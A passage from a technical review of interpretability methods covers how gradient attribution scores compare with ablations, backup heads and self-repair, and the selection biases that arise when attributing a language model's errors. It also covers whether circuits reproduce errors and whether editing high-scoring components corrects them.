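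Removing several components together can do much more damage than their individual ablations predict. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) examined a small model trained to sort numbers and identified components with high gradients but little effect when ablated. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the single results predict, but that figure compares the joint loss with the average single loss. A typical training run had only three or four such heads, so the joint loss was probably closer to four times the sum of the single losses.

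Ye treats the high gradients as a failure of attribution. But they may reflect a real dependence, since the joint ablation showed that the model needed these components as a group. Ye's score is the size of the loss gradient with respect to the component's weights, so the result doesn't directly apply to gradient-times-activation.

### Backups that become active after an ablation

In the formula above, both components are always active. A *backup*, by contrast, contributes little until another component fails. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which mapped GPT-2 small's circuit for the names task, reported the first examples. Some heads in that circuit, called *name movers*, copy the right name to the output. Others, called *backup name movers*, normally don't do this but begin to when researchers knock out the regular ones.

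Gradient scores miss backup components. Suppose a = 1, a later component computes b = 1 − a as a backup, and M = a + b. In the intact model, b is 0 and M is 1. Ablating a raises b to 1, so M stays at 1. Ablating b alone also leaves M unchanged, but ablating both lowers it to 0. The gradient for a is zero because its direct effect of 1 cancels with its effect of −1 through b. All three gradient scores for b are also zero, because they multiply by the difference between its activation and its baseline, and both are 0. This includes integrated gradients, which divided the credit correctly in the previous example.

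*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on the same circuit. Removing three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Their method finds backups by ablating each candidate twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them, and ranking the candidates by how much the effect grows. In the toy example, the effect of removing b grows from 0 to 1 once a is gone. They judged each ranking by the probability that a known backup head ranks above another head, where 0.5 is guessing:

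| Ranking method | Probability |
|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.60 |
| Attribution patching | 0.65 |
| EAP-IG | 0.58 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop | 0.67 |
| Growth in the ablation effect | 0.94 |
| Growth in the AtP\* score | 0.94 |

Gradients did as well as ablations once the researchers computed them both before and after the removal, so the failure came from looking only at the intact model. The result also depended on which heads were removed. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the probability fell to 0.40. The main limitation is that someone must know which components to remove first. The evidence is also weaker outside this well-studied circuit. Across twelve further tests, the average rank correlation between growth and independently measured repair was only 0.12.

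Researchers don't fully agree on which heads are backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four heads most similar to name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. When the name movers were removed, another backup head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and one changed from harming the right answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. Vaidyanathan's team replaced activations with those from an altered sentence, so whether a head counts as a backup may depend partly on how researchers remove the name movers.

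### How much do later components compensate?

This compensation, called *self-repair*, also occurs in models other than GPT-2. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model as it completed factual statements. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Sometimes another attention layer contributed more. In other cases, late MLP layers that had been lowering the logit of the model's top answer now lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

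Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after ablating single heads on ordinary text in several model families. They measured it as the head's direct effect on the correct word's logit minus the fall in that logit after ablation. If the direct effect is 0.5 but ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was usually partial and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

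Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup component. The model divides the final residual stream by a factor that grows with the stream's length, and removing a head often makes the stream shorter. Suppose a head supplies 2 of a margin of 10, and removing it shrinks the factor from 1 to 0.9. The margin becomes 8/0.9 ≈ 8.9, so the ablation shows a loss of 1.1 instead of 2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they consider this only a rough guide. Rescaling hides part of the loss in margin but can't change a yes-or-no answer, because dividing by a positive number never changes the margin's sign.

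### Self-repair in true-or-false verdicts

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four models that judged whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for much of the verdict. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replacing the value of a single layer 18 neuron with its value from the partner statement cut the margin toward the correct verdict, summed over the two statements, from 7.78 to 3.67.

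They then changed these core neurons by different amounts and measured what later components contributed. Many later components had been pushing *against* the correct verdict in the intact model. As the core signal weakened, they pushed less, and under a strong enough intervention they supported the verdict. Over the natural range of activations the change was close to a straight line:

contribution of the later component = constant + slope × strength of the core signal

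Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52, which Ahmad and colleagues call *counterweights*, and positive for 16. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others fairly well (R-squared of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). The ratio of 52 to 16 isn't typical of the models as a whole, because the researchers had selected components that promote or suppress words related to truth.

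Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent self-repair is the release of opposition that was there before the ablation. That is a broad claim to rest mainly on one task, but the distinction helps to explain disagreements between scores and ablations. Suppose a component adds 2 to the margin directly, and a later component responds in one of two ways:

| Later component | Gradient-times-activation | Loss after ablation |
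|---|---|---|
| Always subtracts 70% of the signal | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Adds 1.4 only if the signal falls below 1 | 2 | 0.6 |

In the first row, the gradient passes through the counterweight, so the score includes the counterweight's response and matches the ablation. In the second row, the backup doesn't respond to small changes around the actual activation, so the score leaves out its effect. A score far above the ablation effect may mean that a component switches on during the ablation, although curvature can produce the same gap. Lowering the activation in steps and plotting the margin helps to distinguish a sudden switch from a gradual curve.

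### When the ablation itself is wrong

An ablation can also fail because the code removes the wrong thing. Juli Huang found such an error in existing code for GPT-2 small (*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, 2026). An attention layer computes an output for each head, then mixes these outputs with a matrix before adding them to the residual stream. The faulty code set a head-sized slice to zero *after* the mixing.

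Suppose two heads produce x and y, and the layer mixes them into (x + y, x − y). Removing the first head correctly, before the mixing, gives (y, −y). Setting the first entry to zero after the mixing gives (0, x − y), which still contains the first head's output and has lost part of the second's.

Huang compared the two versions of the ablation on a task in which the model continued a repeated sequence of words. Across all 144 heads, the effects they measured were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001. If a gradient score had disagreed with the faulty ablation, that would have been no evidence about whether the score was right.

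Using accuracy to measure an ablation's effect caused a separate problem. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying questions right, so an ablation could greatly reduce its confidence without changing many answers. It got 0% on simple addition, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which could still fall in both cases. For yes-or-no questions, the margin can be used in the same way and doesn't saturate.

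Even a correct ablation with a sensitive target needs a comparison, since removing almost any head may do some damage. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying examples and tested them on 100 others. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind matched the selected five.

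The effect was real, but it wasn't clearly specific to copying. Removing the same heads also lowered the log-probability of correct sums by about 0.27. The difference between the tasks was not statistically significant (p = 0.078), and a larger rerun gave weaker evidence of a difference (p = 0.274). Huang also removed the heads one at a time, so the study couldn't detect redundancy among them.

### What an ablation needs before it can overrule a score

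The ablation and the score should use the same target, baseline and questions, or they may disagree because they measure different things. The code should also be tested. Huang checked that the intervention changed only the chosen head's output before mixing, and that switching it off restored the model's original output exactly. Another quick check is to scale the component's activation to 99% of its value. The margin should then fall by about 1% of the gradient-times-activation score. If it doesn't, and the model has no sudden jump at that point, the code is changing something else or the gradient is wrong.

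The results should include the number of flips and, for each question, the original margin and how much it changed. An average change of 0.4 is large when most margins are near 0.2 and small when they are near 4. Removing random components, and other components from the same layers, shows how much damage to expect from any removal. This comparison should use questions other than those used to choose the component. To claim that a component specifically serves one kind of decision, the researcher also has to show that removing it does less harm to other kinds.

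With these checks, a large ablation effect can be believed over a score near zero, because the model's output did change. A small ablation effect alone is not enough to reject a high score. It shows that the model can do without this one component, which is enough for someone who wants to delete it. To show that the component contributes nothing, the researcher should also remove it together with likely substitutes, and repeat the ablation with later components held at their original outputs. Gong and colleagues used this last test on the eight known backups. After they removed the name movers, holding the backups fixed reduced the margin by a further 0.57.

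No one can test every group of components. The attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B alone form 523,776 pairs and more than 178 million sets of three, so a finding of no effect applies only to the groups the researcher removed.

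## Do scores on wrong answers identify what caused them?

A researcher can try to explain a false positive by scoring every component toward the correct answer and naming the one with the most negative score as the cause. In case D of the toy model, with a zero baseline, that component is f, which contributes 1 toward the wrong yes. But "f caused the error" can mean several things, and a score computed only on the error supports only the weakest of them.

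### Four meanings of "caused the error"

| Claim | Is it true of f in case D? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| It pushed toward the wrong answer | Yes, by 1 | A label-conditioned score on the error |
| It pushed that way more than on similar correct cases | No, it pushes by 1 in every case | The same score on those correct cases |
| Without it, the answer would have been right | Yes, the margin would have been −0.5 | An ablation |
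| It explains this error and not yes answers in general | No, case B's correct yes also depends on it | Scores and ablations on both errors and correct yes answers |

Even the claim that a component pushed the model toward the wrong answer depends on the baseline. When the baseline is case C, the scores point to e instead of f.

A component can also contribute to an error by pushing too weakly toward the correct answer. In case D, e has a positive score toward the correct answer, "no", but its push is only 0.5, compared with 2 in case C.

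When many components contribute to a wrong answer, removing any single one may not be enough to correct it. Similarly, *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) found that no single attention head carried the wrong sign when language models made sign errors in mathematics.

Developers usually care most about the last claim in the table. If a component produces the model's correct yes answers as well as its false positives, removing it replaces false positives with false negatives. Without f, the toy model gets case D right and case B wrong, so it still answers three of the four cases correctly.

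### Why some component always looks guilty

A negative score toward the correct answer is weak evidence because an error nearly guarantees that one will exist. The argument has three premises:

1. The answer is wrong, so the margin toward the correct answer is negative.
2. The scores satisfy completeness, so they add up to this margin minus the baseline's margin.
3. The baseline's margin is zero.

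The scores therefore add up to a negative number, so at least one must be negative. This is true whatever went wrong. The model may have misread the passage, lacked a fact or leaned toward yes, or the answer key may be wrong. If the key wrongly gave no as the answer in case A, the model's confident yes would count as an error, and component e, which had read the evidence correctly, would get the worst score, −2.

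The guarantee fails if the baseline's margin isn't zero. With case A as the baseline for case D, the scores toward no are 2.5 for e and 0 for f, so neither component appears responsible for the wrong answer. Gradient-times-activation and attribution patching don't generally satisfy completeness, so their scores might not add up to a negative number either, though they usually do when these methods approximate the change in margin reasonably well.

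Looking only at false positives makes the problem worse. The correct answer is then always no, so every component that pushes toward yes seems to cause the error, and the one that pushes hardest seems to be the main cause. On true positives, the same push would look helpful. The ranking shows how the model arrives at yes, but not why it wrongly did so on these questions.

Selecting only errors can make unbiased components look biased. Suppose three components each contribute +1 or −1 to the margin at random, with equal probability and independently of each other and of the correct answer. Each component then averages zero over all questions. The model outputs yes when at least two contributions are positive, which happens in four of the eight equally likely combinations. Each component is positive in three of those four, so it averages +0.5 when the output is yes. Because the contributions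 don't depend on the correct answer, this average is the same on false positives, where the correct answer is no, so each component's average score toward the correct answer is −0.5.

This shift follows a general formula:

average over selected questions − average over all questions = (covariance of the score with selection) / (share of questions selected)

In the example, selection is 1 when the model says yes and 0 otherwise. Dividing the covariance of 0.25 by the share of 0.5 gives the shift of 0.5. Pan and Pan (2026) derive the formula for a different problem in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*. They edited a step in a model's written reasoning about arithmetic and checked whether the final answer changed to match. For the model GLM-5.3, counting only the problems it had originally answered correctly raised the measured rate of matching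 changes by 7.4 percentage points. Differences in the number of operations per problem accounted for about 43% of this gap, partly because the correct answers included more of the easy problems.

Selection also creates misleading relationships between components. In the coin example, the components are independent over all questions, but among the yes answers, if one is −1, the other two must be +1. Statisticians call this *collider bias*. According to *cc-Shapley* (2026), it can reverse the sign of an input feature's attribution when the attribution comes from observational data, and only an intervention can remove it. A gradient score for a single question is computed from the model itself, so it doesn't have this problem, but patterns across a collection of errors do.

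### Comparing errors with similar correct answers

Scores on errors are more informative when we compare them with scores on similar questions that the model answered correctly. For a false positive, a natural comparison is a true positive, where yes was the correct answer. Both answers required a push toward yes, so subtracting one set of scores from the other removes anything the model does for every yes. In the coin example, each component averages +0.5 on both false positives and true positives, so the difference is correctly zero.

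In *Answer or Defer?* (2026), models answered yes-or-no questions about brain scans and reported their confidence. One model, Gemma-4-12B, reported an average confidence of 0.970 for false positives, 0.969 for true positives, and 0.905 for both true and false negatives. It was more confident when it said yes, whether or not it was right. Comparing its false positives with its true negatives would therefore make it look more confident when wrong, because the two groups also differ in their answers.

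It also helps to match the margins, since errors often have smaller margins than correct answers. If the scores are complete and the two cases have the same baseline and margin, the differences between their scores add up to zero. A component then no longer has to look guilty just because the answer was wrong. Here is an invented example with three components, one of which responds when the question shares words with the passage:

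| Component | Push toward yes, false positive | Push toward yes, correct yes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant lean | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Shared words | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Evidence | −0.8 | 0.5 | −1.3 |
| Margin | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0 |

On the false positive alone, both the constant lean and the shared-words component look like possible causes of the error. The comparison rules out the lean and leaves only the shared-words component. The evidence component's negative difference isn't a fault, because the component pushed toward no and the correct answer was no. To find out whether it should have pushed harder, we would have to compare the false positive with questions that the model correctly answered no.

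A comparison can also find no difference, as with cases B and D, which the model didn't distinguish. The explanation must then be that the model never extracted some information.

Language models do make errors because a useful component is too weak. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, studied attention heads whose outputs resemble a description of the task, such as "cities" when the prompt asks for a capital. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of these heads, and activated them more strongly, than prompts that failed. For example, a model asked who produces the Bluesmobile, a car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, sometimes names the film instead of Dodge. Replacing the heads' outputs in failed prompts with amplified averages from successful ones corrected some of the answers, so the weakness was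 at least part of the cause. A search for the most negative score would miss these heads, because they contribute toward the correct answer.

A component that explains errors in particular should also matter less to correct answers than to wrong ones. In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that Llama-3.1-8B needed to produce its confident errors on four-choice questions. Turning off these heads lowered accuracy from about 60% to 20%, as one would expect if correct answers needed them too. But turning off the same number of random heads lowered it to 21%, so they may have turned off too many heads for the choice of heads to matter much.

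*CRAFT* (2026) studied medical models that read images and text. It kept only heads whose removal reduced a particular failure on conflicting inputs and did little damage on clean ones. Fewer than 1% of the heads met both conditions.

### Do circuits reproduce a model's errors?

A circuit that explains a model's behaviour should make the same mistakes as the model. Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026) by comparing a circuit's answer with the full model's on each prompt. They reported agreement separately for the model's correct answers and its errors.

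In their main test, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-2 small choose between two names. The correct answer is always the name that occurs once, and an error is always the repeated name. The model made 884 errors on 100,000 test prompts. They evaluated four circuits on all the errors and on 10,000 of the correct answers, replacing everything outside each circuit with average activations. One was the hand-made circuit for this task. The automatic methods ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning found the other three. Edge Pruning uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep.

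| Circuit | Agreement on correct answers | Agreement on errors | Correct answers, matched margins | Errors, matched margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 99.5% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.1% | 11.3% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.0% | 11.1% |

The manual circuit recovered about 96% of the model's average margin, so it would have scored well on the usual test. But it chose the correct name on about 85% of the prompts that the model got wrong. The automatic methods used a target that rewards matching the model's output, whether right or wrong. However, the model erred on only about 1% of the prompts used to find the circuits, so errors had little influence on the result.

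The two columns on the right address a simpler explanation. Replacing activations outside a circuit shifts the margins somewhat, and a small shift can change a near-tie but not a confident answer. If errors are mostly near-ties, a circuit will reproduce a smaller share of them than of correct answers, even if it captures the causes of both equally well. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for a correct answer to pair with each error, with a margin of the same size to within 0.1, and found one for 805 of the 884 errors. The gap shrank for all four circuits but remained between 40 and 82 percentage points.

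On some other tasks, small margins did explain the gap. On multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1-8B's edges agreed with 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors, but with only 46.7% of the correct answers whose margins matched those of the errors. The gap also doesn't appear in every case. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers.

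Matching the size of the margin can't rule out a shift that always favours the correct name. Suppose the full model has a constant push of 0.5 toward the repeated name, and the circuit leaves it out. A correct answer's margin of 0.3 becomes 0.8 in the circuit, so the answer stays correct. A wrong answer's margin of −0.3 becomes 0.2, so the circuit fails to reproduce the error. The circuit would then miss many errors because it lacks a constant rather than information about particular prompts.

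Zhang and colleagues tested this possibility after finding an improved version of the manual circuit. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each restoring one omitted head at one position in the text. They used gradients to make a shortlist, then tested additions exactly, alone and in groups. The search rewarded reproducing errors but penalized additions that lowered agreement on correct answers by more than half a percentage point. The gradient scores therefore combined errors and correct answers.

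The final version of the extended circuit had 63 additions. It was tested on 26,000 new prompts, with 225 errors, against a control that only shifted the original circuit's output toward the repeated name. The size of this shift was chosen on other data so that the control would agree with about as many correct answers as the extended circuit did.

| Version of the manual circuit | Agreement on correct answers | Agreement on errors |
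|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.34% | 14.2% |
| Original with a constant shift | 98.93% | 20.4% |
| Extended with 63 additions | 98.93% | 75.1% |

With either change, the circuit agreed with GPT-2 on about 106 fewer correct answers. The extended circuit reproduced 137 more errors than the original, and the shifted one about 14 more. The constant shift made the circuit choose the repeated name more often, but mostly on prompts where GPT-2 did not. The restored heads must therefore carry information about particular prompts. Random additions with a similar structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors, so the choice of heads mattered too.

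The researchers then traced how the restored heads produced the wrong names. For example, one sentence mentions Sara and Courtney and ends "Courtney gave a bone to", and the model answers "Courtney" instead of "Sara". Some heads in the original circuit normally make the name movers less likely to copy the repeated name. The restored heads changed this signal, partly by supplying information about the object, here the bone. When the researchers replaced that information with what the heads would have taken from the word "snack", the circuit gave the correct name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. When they put only the changed signal into the original circuit's name movers, the circuit gave the wrong name on 120 of the 137.

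These name movers also write the correct name on other prompts. A ranking of direct contributions on the errors alone would probably have identified them as the cause, although the change was in the signal they received.

Giving errors more weight in the circuit search helped less. When errors carried half the total weight, ACDC's circuits reproduced 37.0% of them instead of 9.3%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Taking replacement activations from errors also helped, but shifting the output by a constant worked at least as well.

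The improved circuit comes from one task in one small model. In a further sample of 5,200 prompts, the additions to the circuit lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.85 percentage points, more than the search had allowed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reproducing errors is not enough to explain them. The full model reproduces all its own errors, so the test is informative only when the circuit is much smaller than the model.

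### How many benchmark failures can attribution explain?

In April 2026, Tan, Zhang and colleagues applied attribution to errors on ordinary benchmarks in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. Their target was the logit of the wrong token the model wrote minus the logit of a better alternative, so a positive score means a push toward the error. They scored the words of the prompt and the model's internal states with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, mostly in small Qwen3 models.

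The method was unsuitable for most failures. The researchers had to find the first wrong token and a replacement that would lead the model to a correct answer, and the two tokens' logits had to differ by more than 1.

| Benchmark | Failures collected | Share usable |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 265 | 20.8% |
| Acting as an agent (GAIA2) | 300 | 17.0% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 91 | 40.7% |
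| Writing code (EvalPlus) | 270 | 19.6% |

The most common obstacle on three of the benchmarks was the lack of a suitable replacement. A direct yes-or-no answer avoids this problem because the replacement is always the other word. But if the model reasons in writing before it answers, its first mistake may come much earlier than the yes or no.

On every benchmark except MATH, scores for the prompt's words alone revealed a pattern in most of the usable failures. A detailed analysis of 57 failures from IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus found no explanation in the prompt's words for 23 of them, or 40%. Tracing the scores through the layers gave further clues for some of these, but many mathematical errors remained unexplained. In one, the model had calculated that 1.0175 to the power of 20 was about 1.4 and then wrote the wrong next digit. The exact share explained is uncertain because the usable rates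 in the table imply about 145 failures on these three benchmarks, while the detailed analysis describes its 57 as the complete set.

Whether the scores explained a failure also depended on human judgment. Two annotators agreed in only 47% to 71% of cases across benchmarks before they discussed their criteria. After the discussion, they agreed on 88% of a set of coding failures.

The most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant word. In one example, the prompt prohibited commas, but Qwen3-0.6B wrote one anyway. The word "commas" should have pushed strongly against the comma, but its score showed such a push only in the larger Qwen3-4B. Comparison with a success revealed the missing push, as it did with Yang and colleagues' weak heads.

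Other findings are harder to interpret because the analysis included only failures. Tan and colleagues found that the sources of the score usually changed most sharply between layers 20 and 26 of the 28-layer Qwen3-0.6B. They recommend concentrating corrections on the last six to eight layers, but these layers may be just as important when the model chooses a correct token.

They also found that when a larger model corrected an error, its scores shifted toward the better token, and took this as evidence of genuine improvement. Much of this shift follows from arithmetic. If the larger model prefers the better token, the difference between the logits is negative, and scores that roughly add up to this difference must become negative overall. The shift in scores on the words that state the instruction is more informative, since the total could have changed without it.

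The strongest evidence that high-scoring words help cause errors came from an intervention on 60 failures. Masking the highest-scoring words or word pieces in the prompt, 1.7 on average, stopped the model from preferring the wrong token in every case. Ranking them by plain gradients instead required masking 3.7 on average and succeeded in 96.7% of cases. But the researchers didn't mask words in prompts that the model had answered correctly, so the test doesn't show that the words were specific to the errors. When the margin between the two answers is small, masking a few influential words might reverse a correct answer just as easily.

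### Heads blamed for social bias

Even a comparison between wrong and right answers can mislead if the two groups differ in other ways. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, November 2026) examines a method for finding attention heads responsible for social bias. The model answers questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and a response counts as unfair if it chooses a group and fair if it declines. The method scores each head separately on the two kinds of response, then selects heads with high scores on unfair responses but not on fair ones. The scores measure how closely a head's output aligns with a direction taken from the response, and they don't use gradients.

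Alam applied the method to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. He first suspected that the scores measured response length, because choosing a group takes few words and declining usually takes more. When he scored the heads by comparing long responses with short ones, ignoring fairness, these length scores correlated with the bias scores at −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama. Several other correlational checks also suggested that the bias scores measured length.

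An experiment then ruled out this explanation. Alam asked Qwen the same 60 questions with instructions to answer either briefly or in detail, which produced short fair responses and long unfair ones. Among the brief responses, which averaged ten tokens, length explained only 1% of the variation in the selected heads' scores. Across all responses, the choice of prompt explained 64%. The original correlation had come largely from mixing prompts that produced responses of very different lengths.

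The experiment didn't show that the heads measured bias either. Among the brief responses, being unfair and naming a social group almost always went together (correlation 0.95), so the scores could have reflected either one. More data of the same kind wouldn't separate the two, because the labelling rule counted a response as unfair only if it named a group.

Removing the selected heads did not reduce bias. On 80 new questions, Qwen's share of unfair responses was 76.2% before the ablation and 77.5% after it. Llama's share rose from 70.8% to 79.5%, but the change was not significant. The method's description left some details open, and under another interpretation of its formula, Llama's share fell to 58.2%. But 31% of the responses could no longer be classified, so Alam attributes the fall to damage to the model.

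Two controls make these results easier to interpret. Alam also selected heads with high scores on fair responses but not on unfair ones. Removing them changed 8 of Qwen's responses and 13 of Llama's from fair to unfair, and none the other way, so the experiment could detect an effect. He then removed ten random sets of heads from the same layers as the original selection. Among the nine sets that left Qwen's responses usable, the share of unfair responses ranged from 64% to 100%, so testing only one random set could have been misleading.

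The audit used far fewer questions than the original study (60 instead of 2,516 for selecting the heads) and ran compressed versions of both models. It is still a useful warning for matched comparisons. If most false positives come from one prompt template and most correct yes answers from another, the difference between their scores may reflect the template. The researcher should therefore compare answers to the same template. If another property still separates the errors from the correct answers, the researcher should change that property directly and score the components again.

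## Does changing the highest-scoring components correct the errors?

Removing component f, the apparent cause of the toy model's only error, corrects case D but breaks case B:

| Case | Correct answer | Margin with f | Answer | Margin without f | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 3 | yes, correct | 2 | yes, correct |
| B | yes | 0.5 | yes, correct | −0.5 | no, wrong |
| C | no | −1 | no, correct | −2 | no, correct |
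| D | no | 0.5 | yes, wrong | −0.5 | no, correct |

Accuracy stays at three in four, and no other change to e and f could raise it. Cases B and D have the same activations, so any change that depends only on the activations gives both the same answer, which must be wrong for one of them.

### Counting corrections and breakages

A researcher who tested the removal of f only on errors would report complete success. Such tests are especially easy to pass with yes-or-no questions, because any change that flips a wrong answer corrects it. The researcher therefore has to test the same change on correct answers too.

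Suppose a model is right on a share r of the questions, and a change corrects a share c of its errors and breaks a share b of its correct answers. Then

new accuracy = r(1 − b) + (1 − r)c

If changing the components corrects a fraction c of a model's errors and breaks a fraction b of its correct answers, accuracy rises only if (1 − r)c is greater than rb, where r is the model's original accuracy. For a model that is right 90% of the time, c has to be more than nine times b. Correcting half of this model's errors while breaking 6% of its correct answers would lower its accuracy from 90% to 89.6%.

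Comparing the change with a random change of the same size helps to show whether the choice of component mattered. Errors often have smaller margins than correct answers, so even random noise can flip a larger share of errors than of correct answers.

The other comparison is to shift the decision threshold, counting the model's answer as yes only when the margin exceeds some number t instead of 0. In the toy model, t = 1 gives the same answers as removing f. Shifting the threshold requires no knowledge of the model's internals and can work very well, as it did when Bhatt and Ivanova corrected for a consistent lean toward one answer. Changing a component is better than shifting the threshold only if it corrects more errors while making the same number of correct answers wrong.

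### Plus or minus?

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, from November 2026, tests repairs on a different two-way choice, between a plus and a minus sign. Five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters calculated determinants of 4×4 matrices and solved integrals by parts. The researchers collected 1,528 solutions in which the model wrote a wrong sign and 1,725 correct solutions. In one error, Qwen-2.5-72B calculated every product correctly but wrote a minus instead of a plus, so it got 323 instead of 83.

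The researchers replayed each solution up to the token before the sign and measured the *lead*, the logit of the sign the model had written minus the logit of the other sign. They scored each MLP layer by multiplying its output by the weights that turn the final residual stream into this difference. This score is gradient-times-activation along the direct path from the layer to the output, so it leaves out any effect the layer has through later layers. A few late layers had the highest scores in most of the models, and the same layers also scored highly when the sign was correct.

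A positive score means a push toward the sign the model wrote, so the score is label-conditioned. To find out whether a layer always favours the same sign, the researchers averaged separately over cases where the model wrote minus and cases where it wrote plus. Here are two layers' averages on determinant errors, converted to pushes toward minus:

| Layer | Model wrote minus | Model wrote plus |
|---|---|---|
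| Qwen-2.5-72B, layer 75 | 1.74 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 79 | 1.13 | −2.99 |

Qwen's layer 75 pushes toward minus no matter which sign the model is writing, and the researchers call such a layer a *stamp*. Llama's layer 79 pushes toward whichever sign the model is writing, so it is an *amplifier*. All the stamps among the high-scoring layers favoured minus. The researchers suggest that models learn this from mathematical text, which marks negative numbers with a sign but usually writes positive ones without one. They haven't measured this in training data, but one of Qwen's stamps, layer 78, was already present before instruction tuning.

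The evidence is weaker for amplifiers than for stamps. Grouping cases by the model's answer selects for components that happened to push toward that answer, so a layer that only helped choose the sign would also look like an amplifier. This selection can't explain a stamp, because a stamp pushes against the written sign in one of the two groups.

### Removing the high-scoring layers

High direct scores did not reliably identify components whose removal mattered. One attention head in layer 36 of Phi-4 had an average score of 2.89 on determinant errors, higher than any of that model's MLP layers. Removing it lowered the lead by only 0.46, and had no effect when the experiment was repeated. On integrals, some late heads in Gemma-3-27B had direct scores of almost zero, but removing one of them lowered the lead by 0.45. These heads act through later MLP layers.

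Removing a single MLP layer also did little in most models. On new problems, the largest average drop in the lead was 3.46 in Llama and 0.63 in the other models. Removing five high-scoring layers together had a much larger effect on determinant errors. It lowered the lead by 4.25 in Llama and 2.52 in Qwen, more than any of 40 random sets of five layers. It also flipped 41 of Llama's 192 errors and 24 of Qwen's 147, while the random sets flipped an average of 11.5 and 2.1, respectively.

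A large drop in the lead could leave almost all the answers unchanged. On Llama's integrals, the joint removal cut the average lead from 14.61 to 7.52 but flipped only one of 21 wrong signs.

### Subtracting the minus direction

The main attempt at repair changed two high-scoring layers in each model. The researchers took the difference between the output weights for minus and those for plus, adjusted it for the model's rescaling and shortened it to length 1. The result is a direction d along which a layer's output h favours minus. They then replaced h with

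h − α(h · d)d

If a layer's output has a component of 2 along d, setting α to 1 reduces it to 0, while setting α to 3 changes it to −4. The stronger setting reverses the layer's direct push and doubles its size.

The researchers fixed the layers, the direction and the criteria for success before testing new problems. With α = 3, the subtraction corrected 13 of Llama's 14 wrong minus signs on new integrals and left all 46 correct plus signs unchanged. However, the new problems included only one correct minus sign, and the subtraction flipped it. In the earlier batch, which the researchers had used to choose the layers, it flipped all 23 correct minus signs. Over both batches, it corrected 21 errors and made 24 correct answers wrong.

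The determinant problems included many more correct minus signs:

| Model | Wrong minus signs flipped | Correct minus signs broken | Correct plus signs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 33 of 84 (39%) | 74 of 126 (59%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 62 of 185 (34%) | 92 of 147 (63%) | 42 of 53 (79%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42 of 121 (35%) | 131 of 138 (95%) | 0 of 72 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 11 of 39 (28%) | 66 of 159 (42%) | 0 of 29 |
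| Phi-4 | 6 of 173 (3%) | 2 of 176 (1%) | 1 of 23 (4%) |

In every model except Phi-4, the subtraction flipped a larger share of the correct minus signs than of the wrong ones. Nine of Llama's 42 flips of wrong minus signs were not corrections, because the replayed model already rated plus as more likely and the subtraction moved it to minus. The subtraction also corrected 29 of Llama's 68 wrong plus signs, for a total of 62 corrections against 131 correct signs made wrong. In ordinary use the balance would probably be worse, because Llama solved about 81% of the determinant problems correctly and the sample contains a much higher proportion of errors.

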